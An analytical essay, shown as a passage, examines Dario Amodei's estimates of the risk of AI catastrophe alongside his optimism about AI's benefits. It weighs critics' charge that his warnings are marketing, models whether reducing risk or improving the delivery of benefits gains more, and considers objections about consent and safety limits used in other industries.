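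Amodei gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilization and a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. These estimates are consistent, though he may not have planned them that way. The second describes a broader category of bad outcomes, which must be at least as probable as any narrower category inside it.

### Whether the message changed between 2023 and 2026

Amodei was already expressing optimism in interviews in 2023, which counts against any suspicion that he became optimistic only when he had shares to sell. When he gave his first figure that July, at a *Fortune* conference, he told the audience that he expected things to go really well, and Oreskovic reports that he thought most uses of AI were good and a few were bad.

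The podcast from that October, the source of the 10 to 25 percent range, also covers both the risk and the optimism. According to the chapter list for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a chapter on the probability of catastrophe starts at 1 hour 38 minutes, and one on his "optimistic outlook" follows less than seven minutes later. The optimistic chapter takes up only about the last five minutes of the 1-hour-49-minute episode. Earlier, the host spent about seven minutes on Amodei's biggest safety concerns and also asked whether AI will destroy humanity and whether developers should pause.

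The other long interview from 2023, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, focuses more on danger. The podcast advertised it with the words "bioterrorism, China, cyberattacks, scaling". A chapter of about 15 minutes covers AI's economic usefulness, but that is a much smaller benefit than doubling the human lifespan. So in 2023 Amodei already believed in very large benefits and said so when asked, but he and his interviewers spent much more time on the dangers.

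In his 2024 essay, Amodei acknowledged the imbalance, explaining at the start why he and Anthropic had said little about the upsides and would probably keep talking mostly about risks. The essay changed the proportions of his message much more than its content. It described the benefits in detail, with dates and percentages, where before they had been a hopeful remark at the end of an interview.

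The January 2026 essay is harder to classify. Axios, which received it in advance, presented it as Amodei's warning of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. In the essay, Amodei says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and he disclaims any "certainty or even likelihood". Both statements fit a 25 percent risk. Someone who gives an event a one in four chance doesn't think it likely, and most people would call a three in four chance of avoiding it good odds, though uncomfortable ones with so much at stake.

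The condition that people act carefully may also explain how one person could hold the whole range of figures. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance people act carefully, and that the risk is 10 percent if they do and 40 percent if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. Amodei could say the odds are good if people are careful and still report an overall risk of 25 percent. If he became 80 percent confident that people would be careful, the overall figure would fall to 16 percent.

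None of this confirms the 25 percent estimate. Amodei wrote the disclaimer because AI might advance more slowly than he expects or some of the dangers might never appear, and he gave no probability for either. The essay is compatible with a risk of 10 or 25 percent, and nearly as compatible with 35 percent.

Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizes parts of Amodei's essay but describes it as "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Amodei claims similar consistency for Anthropic, saying in a footnote that the company argued for a cautious, evidence-based approach when warnings about AI were politically popular and still does now that they are unpopular. In 2026 he changed his mind about whether slowing development was feasible, but that was a change of policy, and he gave no new odds of catastrophe with it.

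Amodei connects his optimism and his warnings most directly in his June 2026 interview with Chang. In the extended version, published as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says that he warns a lot about the negative things but that "ultimately we think the positive things will outweigh the negative things".

His claim there to be "increasingly optimistic" seems inconsistent with his 10 to 25 percent estimate, the same range he gave in 2023. If his optimism had grown, the figure should have fallen. He may have meant that he had become more hopeful about the benefits, which would raise q and leave r unchanged. More likely, he repeats the range out of habit when people ask for a number and doesn't adjust it for small changes in his views.

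### Whether hope and fear both serve the company

A person can hold consistent views and still have a financial reason to express them. Fear and hope about AI both rest on the claim that the technology is extremely powerful, and Anthropic sells it. An investor who hears that a product might cure cancer concludes that it is valuable, and may well conclude the same on hearing that it might wreck civilization. A company's warnings can also lead to rules that favor it.

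Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has pressed this charge repeatedly. In June 2025, soon after Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs, Huang said at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that he disagreed with almost all of Amodei's views (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). According to Tech.co's *Nvidia CEO Criticizes Anthropic CEO Over AI Comments*, Huang suggested that Amodei was trying to put Anthropic at the center of AI development. He argued that companies that care about safety should work openly, not build AI "in a dark room" and then ask people to trust them.

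In January 2026 Huang broadened his attack. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* quotes him blaming "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" and raising the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CEO Says You Shouldn’t Talk Bad About AI* reports that he described such people as deeply conflicted. TechSpot points out that Huang named nobody. He also conceded that dismissing either the pessimists or the optimists entirely was "too simplistic".

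Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's tone has varied. Asked in March 2026 how Anthropic could have better handled its contract dispute with the Pentagon, he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). By July he was telling Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense".

Huang also has a conflict of interest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so it loses business if fear slows the spread of AI, which is the danger he described to Axios. Amodei also campaigns against selling advanced chips to China, a market Nvidia would like to serve. His January 2026 essay compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Nvidia also holds a stake in Anthropic, the company whose public statements Huang has been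 attacking.

Critics who don't share Nvidia's interests have made the same charge. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital". In September 2026 his staff came under the same suspicion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

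That episode is weak evidence of marketing. Hubinger was supporting a colleague who had just quit in protest, and he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to advertise.

### Amodei's replies

Amodei answered Huang in July 2025 on the Big Technology podcast. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, introduced him as having come partly "to fire back at those who call him a doomer" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei called the suggestion that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie" and argued that he was the real optimist. According to Fortune, he was targeting Silicon Valley's self-described optimists and accelerationists, a camp close to the investor Marc Andreessen, who published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023.

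In 2026, Chang asked Amodei about the charge of "doom marketing" and about Huang's complaint that he confuses tasks with jobs. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei replied that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing". He said that he discusses possible remedies in every interview and that about five pages of the January essay deal with the difference between tasks and jobs, but that social media reduces all of it to three-second clips.

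Amodei has a point about the clips, since headlines have often been cruder than the warnings they reported. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) was an exception, and recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. But Amodei chose the round numbers that make good clips, the 25 percent risk estimate and the half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and he has repeated them for years.

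In the 2024 essay, Amodei gave four reasons for having said so little about the benefits. He thinks talking about risks achieves more, because market forces will produce many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the risks. He thinks companies that praise their own products sound like propagandists. He dislikes AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks much writing about radical futures is so full of science fiction that most people stop taking it seriously.

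The first fits the formula well, since it means that his words can lower r but can do little for q. The worry about propaganda shows that he anticipated the charge of self-interest two years before the listing. It also makes the 2026 investor video more awkward, because in it he did what he had warned against. He could answer that a company has to explain itself to investors and that he had always believed what he said, but he had set the standard himself.

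### Evidence each way

Amodei mostly doesn't appear to save his optimism for investors and his warnings for politicians and the public, as he would if he were adjusting his message to please each audience. He gave the 10 to 25 percent range to Logan Bartlett, an investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint, in an episode that also covered Amazon's investment in Anthropic. He put warnings in the introduction to his most hopeful essay, and in the January 2026 essay he looked forward to "a hugely better world" on the other side of the danger.

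The balance of benefits and dangers does differ a great deal between the essays. All five main sections of the 2024 essay concern benefits, while all five groups in the January essay are dangers. Someone who read only one essay would learn that the other side exists but get little sense of how large it is. The investor video is the main exception, at least as reporters quoted it.

The essay's timing is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem. Amazon announced a further $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, about six weeks after the essay appeared. But Anthropic has raised money so often that almost anything Amodei publishes comes out close to some deal. The October 2023 podcast in which he gave a frightening figure also came soon after an Amazon investment. There seems to be no public evidence that he timed the essay for investors.

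The policies he supports are more revealing, because some of them would work against Anthropic's interests. He backed two state laws on AI transparency, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company using safety rules to crush small competitors would not want that exemption. He suggests that governments might tax AI companies in particular. He also lists AI companies among the actors that might use AI to seize power, just below governments, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. However, his favorite policy, keeping advanced chips out of China, would hold back some of Anthropic's most serious competitors. He gives security reasons for it, which may be good ones, but supporting it doesn't require him to put his principles ahead of profit.

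He and the other founders have also pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. This weakens the idea that he is motivated only by money, although a fifth of his stake in a company worth around a trillion dollars is still a fortune, and money isn't the only thing people want from running such a company.

### What the warnings have cost

Amodei offers two sacrifices as proof that Anthropic means what he says. The company cut off access to its models in China, which he says cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant fraction of its revenue. It also held back a model called Mythos from public release because attackers might use it to break into computer systems. Mythos had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. According to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said releasing it would have helped the company commercially.

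The loss of Chinese customers is the stronger evidence. Refusing to sell to them could not have been a way to impress them, and the lost revenue was large for Anthropic at the time. Still, leaving China fit a position Amodei already held for geopolitical reasons, so it shows his willingness to give up revenue for his views on authoritarian states more clearly than it shows how worried he is about AI itself.

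Withholding Mythos may have been both a real sacrifice for Anthropic and excellent publicity, and the public facts don't show how much it was of each. Amodei recalled that some of the companies that tried it early called it a "super weapon" and begged Anthropic not to release it. That reaction could greatly help Anthropic's reputation, and Chang asked him about people who thought the whole affair was just good marketing.

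The warnings have not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei writes that many people told him to stop criticizing government policy because it might bring the company unfavorable treatment, and that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year he ignored them. He uses this to show that a company can speak honestly and prosper, but a critic could use the same number to argue that fear sells. The rise doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast, more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and customers were buying software that worked. Anthropic had not lost its position through either sacrifice by June 2026, when Amodei said that its models were "very far ahead" of the competition.

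## Whether risk is the main obstacle to a very good future

Even if Amodei's hopes and his risk figures are both right, they don't determine what people should work on. At the start of his 2024 essay, he says one of his main reasons for concentrating on risks is that they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. If he is right, people who want the cures should spend most of their effort on preventing disasters, because the cures will mostly come without their help.

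### The argument step by step

Amodei never states the argument formally, but most of it appears in a short passage of the 2024 essay, under the heading "Maximize leverage". The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Powerful market forces drive the development of AI, so the technology and many of its benefits will come whatever any one person does, unless a disaster prevents them.
2. The size of the risks is still open, and people's actions can change it greatly.
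3. People should put their effort where it changes the outcome most.
4. People who want the good future should therefore work mainly on the risks.

The probability of a very good future is (1 − r) × q, where r is the chance of catastrophe and q is the probability that AI's benefits are delivered if catastrophe is avoided. The argument is that r is easier to change than q.

The passage on leverage supports a weaker claim than that risk is "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. It is about where effort makes a difference, so a reader could accept it and still believe that other large obstacles remain but are harder to move. Amodei also writes that "many (not all)" of the benefits seem inevitable, which gives no reason to neglect the rest.

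In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested the opposite to Amodei, that the benefits of AI are the fragile part. Tennessee legislators had just introduced a bill making it an offense to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support. Patel feared that a patchwork of such state laws would keep better health and mental health care from ordinary people without reducing the dangers Amodei worries about. Amodei called the bill "dumb" but expected little harm from such laws. He said that most of these bills never pass and that officials often interpret the ones that do in ways that weaken them. He also argued that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money.

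His evidence was the sale of advanced chips to China. He thinks the case against it is very clear and fits the beliefs of almost everyone in Congress, yet the sales go ahead because "there's so much money riding on it". The example shows how strong commercial pressure can be, but the companies are making money from something Amodei considers dangerous, so it is poor evidence that the market will favor the good uses of AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", but he argues that regulation changes which uses are profitable, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. On that view, governments can affect q as well as r.

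Amodei's claim that people can change the risks is easier to accept. In November 2026 he explained it with specific cases. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer has put in place and tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

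He also thinks competition can make companies more careful. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If that is true, market forces reduce risk as well as produce benefits, and the difference is in how much they do of each.

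Companies still have more financial reason to drop safeguards than to stop selling a cancer drug that works, because patients pay for drugs that help them, whereas a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who are not the company's customers. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. He worried that other companies would drop theirs to save money.

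### Health, poverty, democracy and work

The argument is strongest for health. Amodei notes that medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used. Developing a drug is slow and cumbersome, but once a good one exists, doctors generally prescribe it and patients take it.

Amodei worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines. Those least able to make good decisions might reject the tools that would help them decide better, and fall further behind. He expects this "opt-out problem" to fade, because most people eventually adopt a useful technology when they can choose for themselves. He thinks technologies such as nuclear power run into trouble when the decision is collective and political. If he is right, the main obstacle for medicine should be the agencies that approve drugs, since they decide for everyone.

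Poverty is a harder case for Amodei. Output per person in the United States, about $75,000 a year, is nearly 40 times that of sub-Saharan Africa. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other, people may distrust treatments that work, and automation may make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialized to develop. Markets will help, as they did when cell phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. But he writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else, which suggests he does not think shared benefits are inevitable.

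He was blunter with Patel, saying that the bigger worry is the developing world, "where we don't have functioning markets". He also mentioned a person in rural Mississippi who might miss out on a cure. Anthropic works with philanthropists who deliver medicine in Africa, India and Latin America, which he said "won't happen on its own". So by his own account, the premise about market forces fails in the places where the most people die of treatable diseases. Effort also makes a large difference there. Amodei was an early donor to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and learned from it that some health charities are far more effective than others.

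On democracy, Amodei argues that even if AI greatly reduced disease, poverty and inequality, people would still threaten one another. At the start of the 20th century, many thought they had put war behind them, and two world wars followed. Twenty years ago, American policymakers believed that trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer, but it did not. He concludes that anyone who wants AI to favor democracy is "going to have to fight for that outcome".

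Preventing catastrophe would help protect democracy, since one of the catastrophes Amodei fears is a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. It would not produce the better democracy he also hopes for, in which AI makes courts fairer and helps people claim every public service the law entitles them to. Somebody would have to build those systems and persuade governments to use them.

The same is largely true of work and income. Amodei wrote in 2024 that "exploitative or dystopian directions" are possible for the economy and that people will probably have to fight for a good result. By June 2026 he thought AI might leave economies stuck at very fast growth and very high inequality. Governments would then no longer need to encourage growth, and their main problem would be sharing its proceeds. His proposals include tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance,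 which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If the demand for labor falls permanently, he also proposes long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

Anthropic's economic policy framework, published that month, describes the economic transition as "not predetermined". In 2024 Amodei used the same phrase for the risks, to explain why they deserved more attention than the benefits. If the sharing of the benefits is not predetermined either, his contrast between risks and benefits no longer holds for the economy.

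The best evidence for Amodei's view that risk is the main obstacle is at the end of his 2024 essay. He argues there that people who try to imagine a good world keep arriving at roughly the same one, because fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue against and their effects add up over time, while those of destructive impulses often don't. He illustrates this with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a free and generous society beats the emperor of a brutal one at the empire's own game. He thinks humanity was already heading toward democracy and Enlightenment values, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". If so, a world that avoided catastrophe would probably turn out well.

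The novel is weak evidence because its author chose who wins the game. The tendency may be real, but it has taken centuries and suffered terrible reversals, while Amodei's forecasts cover 5 to 10 years. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark, earlier in the same essay, that the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely.

### What "risk" would have to mean

Whether risk is "the only thing" in the way of a very good future depends on what counts as a risk. If the word covers every way of failing to reach that future, including slow drug trials, corrupt governments and cures that never get to poor countries, Amodei's claim is true almost by definition. It also gives no guidance, because even distributing malaria vaccines would count as reducing risk.

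This broad meaning also conflicts with his figures. If r is 0.25 and q is 0.5, the chance of a very good world is 0.375, so the chance of falling short of it is 0.625. Amodei has never given a risk figure near that. His 25 percent would fit this broad meaning only if he were certain that everything else would go right.

If "risk" means catastrophe, the claim that risk is the main obstacle to a very good future is specific, but Amodei's own 2024 essay contradicts it. The world could avoid catastrophe while Africa stays poor, democracy retreats and most people lack a secure income. Amodei ends the essay by saying that everyone must do their part "both to prevent risks and to fully realize the benefits", which treats preventing risks and realizing the benefits as separate tasks.

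He may have meant something in between, such as the five groups of risks in the January 2026 essay. Those include dictatorship and mass unemployment, but not slow drug approval or a lack of clinics. On this reading, the sentence is close to the truth for patients in rich countries, who will probably get the new medicines if nothing terrible happens first, but it is wrong for patients in poor countries.

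Amodei probably never meant the sentence as a precise claim. He uses it to explain that he is not a "doomer", and it makes that point well. Calling risk "the main thing" in the way, rather than "the only thing", would have been more accurate, though whether even that is right depends on how large the other obstacles are.

### Drug approval as an obstacle

Amodei also sees drug regulation as an obstacle. In June 2026 he said that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory process of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency. This is partly because both agencies assume that a new drug probably doesn't work and may well be unsafe. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, with larger effects and fewer safety problems, and predicts that without reform they will "simply jam or overload this system".

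Amodei worries more that regulators will hold back progress in medicine than that they will miss something dangerous. With AI itself, he has the opposite worry and wants governments to be able to block unsafe models.

The 7 to 8 years matter a great deal because the forecast covers only 5 to 10. At the current speed, a drug that AI designed on the first day would not reach patients within five years, and one that entered the process after the third year would not reach them within ten. In the 2024 essay he allowed about a year for each drug. He still thinks trials will be shorter for drugs with large effects, even without any change in the rules, but he no longer seems willing to rely on that.

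Most of his proposals are fairly modest. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments, so that they can adopt the methods as soon as they work. AI models might predict how a drug moves through the body, what it does there, or whether it is toxic, which would spare researchers tests on several animal species. They might pick the right dose in advance, so that trials need to compare fewer doses. They might supply a "synthetic control arm", a comparison group built from data, so that trials need fewer patients. He also wants better surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the result doctors care about. Beyond these, he suggests more radical and flexible routes to approval, because he expects many extremely effective treatments to appear soon.

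Surrogate endpoints would save the most time in the study of aging and Alzheimer's, where the real result can take decades to appear. They are also the riskiest of these ideas. A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient, and the surest way to find out is the long trial the surrogate replaced. Amodei says he does not want "a crop of snake-oil drugs". His plan avoids that only if agencies hold the AI methods to a high standard before accepting them, and meeting that standard will also take time.

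Faster approval mainly raises q, but Amodei points out that it may also lower r. A system that can clear new vaccines quickly also defends against biological attack, and better treatment of mental illness might make societies more stable.

The June essay gives drug approval most of a section and delivery to developing countries barely a sentence. This is odd, because Amodei had told Patel a few months earlier that he was only "a little worried" about slow approval in rich countries and more worried about poor ones. One explanation is that he was writing mainly about American policy, and Congress can change the FDA.

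### Benefits that bring dangers

In January 2026 Amodei also considered what might go wrong if the benefits of AI do arrive. His last group of risks includes botched attempts to raise human intelligence, lives directed by AI, and "uploads" (human minds running as software), whose dangers he finds disquieting. He also wonders whether an AI might invent a religion and convert millions, or whether most people might become addicted to talking to AI systems without anyone forcing them to.

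Mirror life is the clearest example of how a medical advance could turn into a catastrophe. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same version. Scientists have good reason to make the opposite version, because medicines built from it might last longer in the body. But if someone made a whole mirror-image organism that could reproduce, existing enzymes might be unable to break it down. In the worst case, Amodei writes, it could spread without limit and destroy all life on Earth.

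In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against research toward creating mirror bacteria. According to the report published with their letter, someone could plausibly create them within "one to few decades". If AI sped up biology tenfold, that would become one to a few years. Amodei stresses that the science is very uncertain, and that only an AI far more capable than those of January 2026 could help someone create them.

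Amodei also suggests that advances in biology may let attackers target people of a particular ancestry, which would motivate some people who have no interest in killing at random.

These dangers strengthen the case for working on risk and weaken the premise that market forces will deliver the benefits. A company competing to develop longer-lasting drugs has commercial reasons to learn how to make mirror molecules, but few to consider where the research could lead. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent such problems, but he says this is "not guaranteed".

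### What one point of risk is worth

A worked example shows when risk is the better target. Suppose a very good world is worth 10, an ordinary world 3 and a catastrophe 0. The chance of catastrophe, r, is 0.25, and the chance of a very good world if there is no catastrophe, q, is 0.5. Without a catastrophe, the world is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 on average. With the chance of catastrophe included, the future is worth 0.75 × 6.5 = 4.875.

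Now suppose somebody can either lower r by one percentage point or raise q by one.

- Lowering r from 0.25 to 0.24 gives one more chance in a hundred of a world worth 6.5, a gain of 0.01 × 6.5 = 0.065.
- Raising q from 0.50 to 0.51 turns an ordinary world into a very good one, a gain of 7, in one more case out of a hundred. It pays off only if there is no catastrophe, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.75 × 7 = 0.0525.

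Risk is the better target here, by about a quarter. The result changes with q.

| Delivery probability (q) | Gain from one point less risk | Gain from one point more delivery | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.0525 | Delivery |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.0525 | Risk |
| 0.8 | 0.086 | 0.0525 | Risk |

The two are equal when q is about 0.32. Above that, the more confident people are that a surviving world would turn out well, the more they gain by making sure it survives. Amodei's optimism therefore supports his focus on risk, though his doubts about poverty and democracy weaken the case for that focus because they lower q.

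The value of an ordinary world matters just as much. If an ordinary world were worth nothing, cutting risk by a point would gain 0.05 and improving delivery by a point would gain 0.075. If it were worth 6, cutting risk would gain 0.08 and improving delivery only 0.03. Most people would presumably rate an ordinary future, with roughly today's mix of progress and disappointment, far above the collapse of civilization, which favors Amodei's view.

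The research organization Forethought has published a similar model and reached the opposite conclusion. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value by the value of the future if people survive, which it calls Flourishing and measures as a share of the best feasible future. With survival at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent, an extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as an extra point of survival. With 65 and 50 percent, the most cautious pair in the paper's table, it is still worth 1.3 times as much. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* concludes that making the future wonderful should perhaps be the main focus.

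Most of the disagreement comes from the scale used to value outcomes. Forethought counts the very distant future and thinks the best possible outcome is so good that a decent one achieves only a small part of its value. The example above gives an ordinary world 30 percent of the best outcome's value, so turning it into a very good one gains less than it would on Forethought's scale. Amodei hopes for cures, prosperity and freedom within a decade or so, and on that scale 30 percent for an ordinary world seems reasonable, and perhaps low.

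Forethought also makes a point that does apply to Amodei. The worlds in which disaster comes close are probably badly run, so preventing disaster in one of them may gain less than the average suggests. Suppose again that people are as likely to be careful as careless, with a risk of 10 percent if they are careful and 40 percent if not, and that q is 0.7 in the careful world and 0.3 in the careless one. The average risk is still 0.25 and the average q is still 0.5, but four out of five catastrophes would happen in the careless world, where a future without catastrophe is worth only 5.1. If safety work cut the risk in both worlds by the same proportion, lowering the average risk by one percentage point would gain about 0.057 instead of 0.065. That is only slightly more than the 0.0525 from delivery.

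### What each kind of work costs

Gains per point are enough to choose between reducing risk and improving delivery only if a point of each takes the same effort. With q at 0.5, reducing risk is the better choice as long as a point takes less than about 1.24 times the effort of a point of delivery. With q at 0.8, the limit is about 1.64 times. If it took twice the effort, improving delivery would be the better choice in both cases.

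A given budget might instead remove a fixed share of a problem, rather than a fixed number of points. Removing a hundredth of the risk would then gain about 0.016, and removing a hundredth of the chance that delivery fails would gain about 0.026. Improving delivery would gain more at q = 0.5, and reducing risk would gain more only when q is above about 0.64. Someone as hopeful as Amodei would still choose to reduce risk, but someone who shared his doubts about democracy might not.

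Nobody appears to have measured what would have to be given up to reduce these risks, but Amodei's essays contain some clues. Some measures seem to require little sacrifice. In January 2026 Amodei cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. No federal law required them to screen orders, and such a law would presumably be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. In September 2026 he said that slowing AI enough to gain an extra year or two for safety research could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, though the drawbacks would include delaying AI's benefits.

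Other safety work is wasteful. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei says that when Anthropic fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers turn out not to be on the list. Reducing one risk can also raise another. He wrote in January that taking time to build AI safely is in real tension with keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, so lowering one risk by a percentage point may lower the total by less than a point.

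Delivery work varies at least as much. Drug companies already spend heavily on getting profitable medicines to patients in rich countries, so extra money from anyone else would probably add little, as Amodei's point about markets implies. The same money could do far more where patients can't pay. Some delivery work also creates risks. With the values used here, and with r at 0.25 and q at 0.5, a research program that raised q by one percentage point would do harm overall if it also raised r by more than about 0.8 of a point. Faster vaccine approval might raise q and lower r.

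The answer also depends on who is acting. Amodei offered the argument about leverage to explain what he and Anthropic choose to talk about, and for them it is a good one. An AI company decides how to train and test its models and when to hold them back, so it can act on r directly, but it doesn't run clinics or approve drugs. A health minister in Malawi or an official at the FDA has almost no influence over how companies train AI, but has a good deal of influence over whether a cure reaches the people who need it.

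## The objection that a one-in-four risk forbids building the technology

An AI company can act directly on the risk of catastrophe because its own models are one source of that risk. Some critics therefore think Amodei has drawn the wrong conclusion from his figures. They argue that if AI has up to a one-in-four chance of ending in catastrophe, nobody should build it, however good the future would be if nothing went wrong.

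### Risking other people's lives

This objection can be made even if Amodei is right about both the danger and the cures. A patient can accept a dangerous operation because she is risking her own life and is free to refuse. Amodei's estimated 10 to 25 percent risk of catastrophe applies to everybody, and almost nobody has had a chance to accept or refuse it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares releasing a new AI model to a taxi ride. A passenger is in the car with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström then imagines Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. Häggström thinks Altman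 has more reason for restraint than the driver, because the stakes are far larger, nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds, and Altman would not be asking the people he puts at risk, as the driver did.

The strongest part of the comparison is the failure to ask the passengers. The larger stakes count in both directions, because AI companies offer far more than five minutes saved. Häggström was writing about a single commercial product, whereas Amodei hopes to cure most diseases, and a benefit that large could justify some risk that a quicker taxi ride could not. But a larger benefit only gives the passengers a better reason to agree, and does not entitle the driver to decide for them.

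Häggström accepts that people have to tolerate some risk, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of AI wiping out humanity that a person would accept. He put his own at 2 percent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Amodei's lowest figure is five times Aaronson's limit, although it covers more than extinction. Häggström does not state his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each new release carried a separate 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

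How people would consent is less clear. In medicine, each patient can refuse. If every person on Earth could veto a technology that affects everyone, nobody could build anything large, but without a veto some people would face a risk they had rejected. Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't fit and that AI companies need collective consent through democracy instead. That would require election campaigns centered on AI risk and voters who understand it, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

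The demand for public consent is weaker than a flat rule against gambling with other people's lives, because an informed majority might vote to take the risk. It is also unclear whose votes would count, since elections are national and a catastrophe might cross borders. But no electorate has approved a 10 to 25 percent risk of catastrophe, so the objection holds against the companies as they operate now.

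Amodei is more careful about consent when he discusses regulation than when he discusses building AI. In January 2026 he wrote that governments should keep AI laws light, partly because they can "coerce unwilling actors" who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. But AI companies also put unwilling people at risk, including those who doubt that the companies can control their AI, and they don't need a law to do it. Amodei supports some rules and wants citizens to understand the issue, but he doesn't make Anthropic's work wait for the public's agreement.

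### Odds in other industries

Max Tegmark, a physicist who researches AI safety at MIT, replied to Amodei's 2024 essay that October in *The Hopium Wars*. He points out that regulators already set numerical limits for dangerous machines. By his figures, the chance of a jet engine failing in any hour, or of a nuclear reactor melting down in any year, must be less than 0.0001 percent. He wants similar guarantees for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He would apply them to development as well as sale, because an uncontrollable system is dangerous even before it is sold.

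Amodei's figure is far above these limits. He has attached no date to it, but even on the generous assumption that the risk is spread evenly over a century, a 25 percent chance is about 0.29 percent a year, nearly 3,000 times Tegmark's limit for a reactor. Spread over ten years, it is about 28,000 times the limit. A meltdown would also be a far smaller disaster than the collapse of civilization, so a consistent regulator would presumably set a lower limit for AI.

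Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from parts they understand, while Amodei's figure may mostly express uncertainty. But an airline that said it was very uncertain whether its planes would crash would not get permission to fly. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. In 2024 Tegmark challenged the companies to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI. Two years later Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that the company still had no such plan for superintelligence. That same week, Fortune (2026) reports, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety.

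Amodei agrees that 25 percent is too high and wants compulsory safety testing, but he does not accept that companies must stop until the risk is as low as aviation's.

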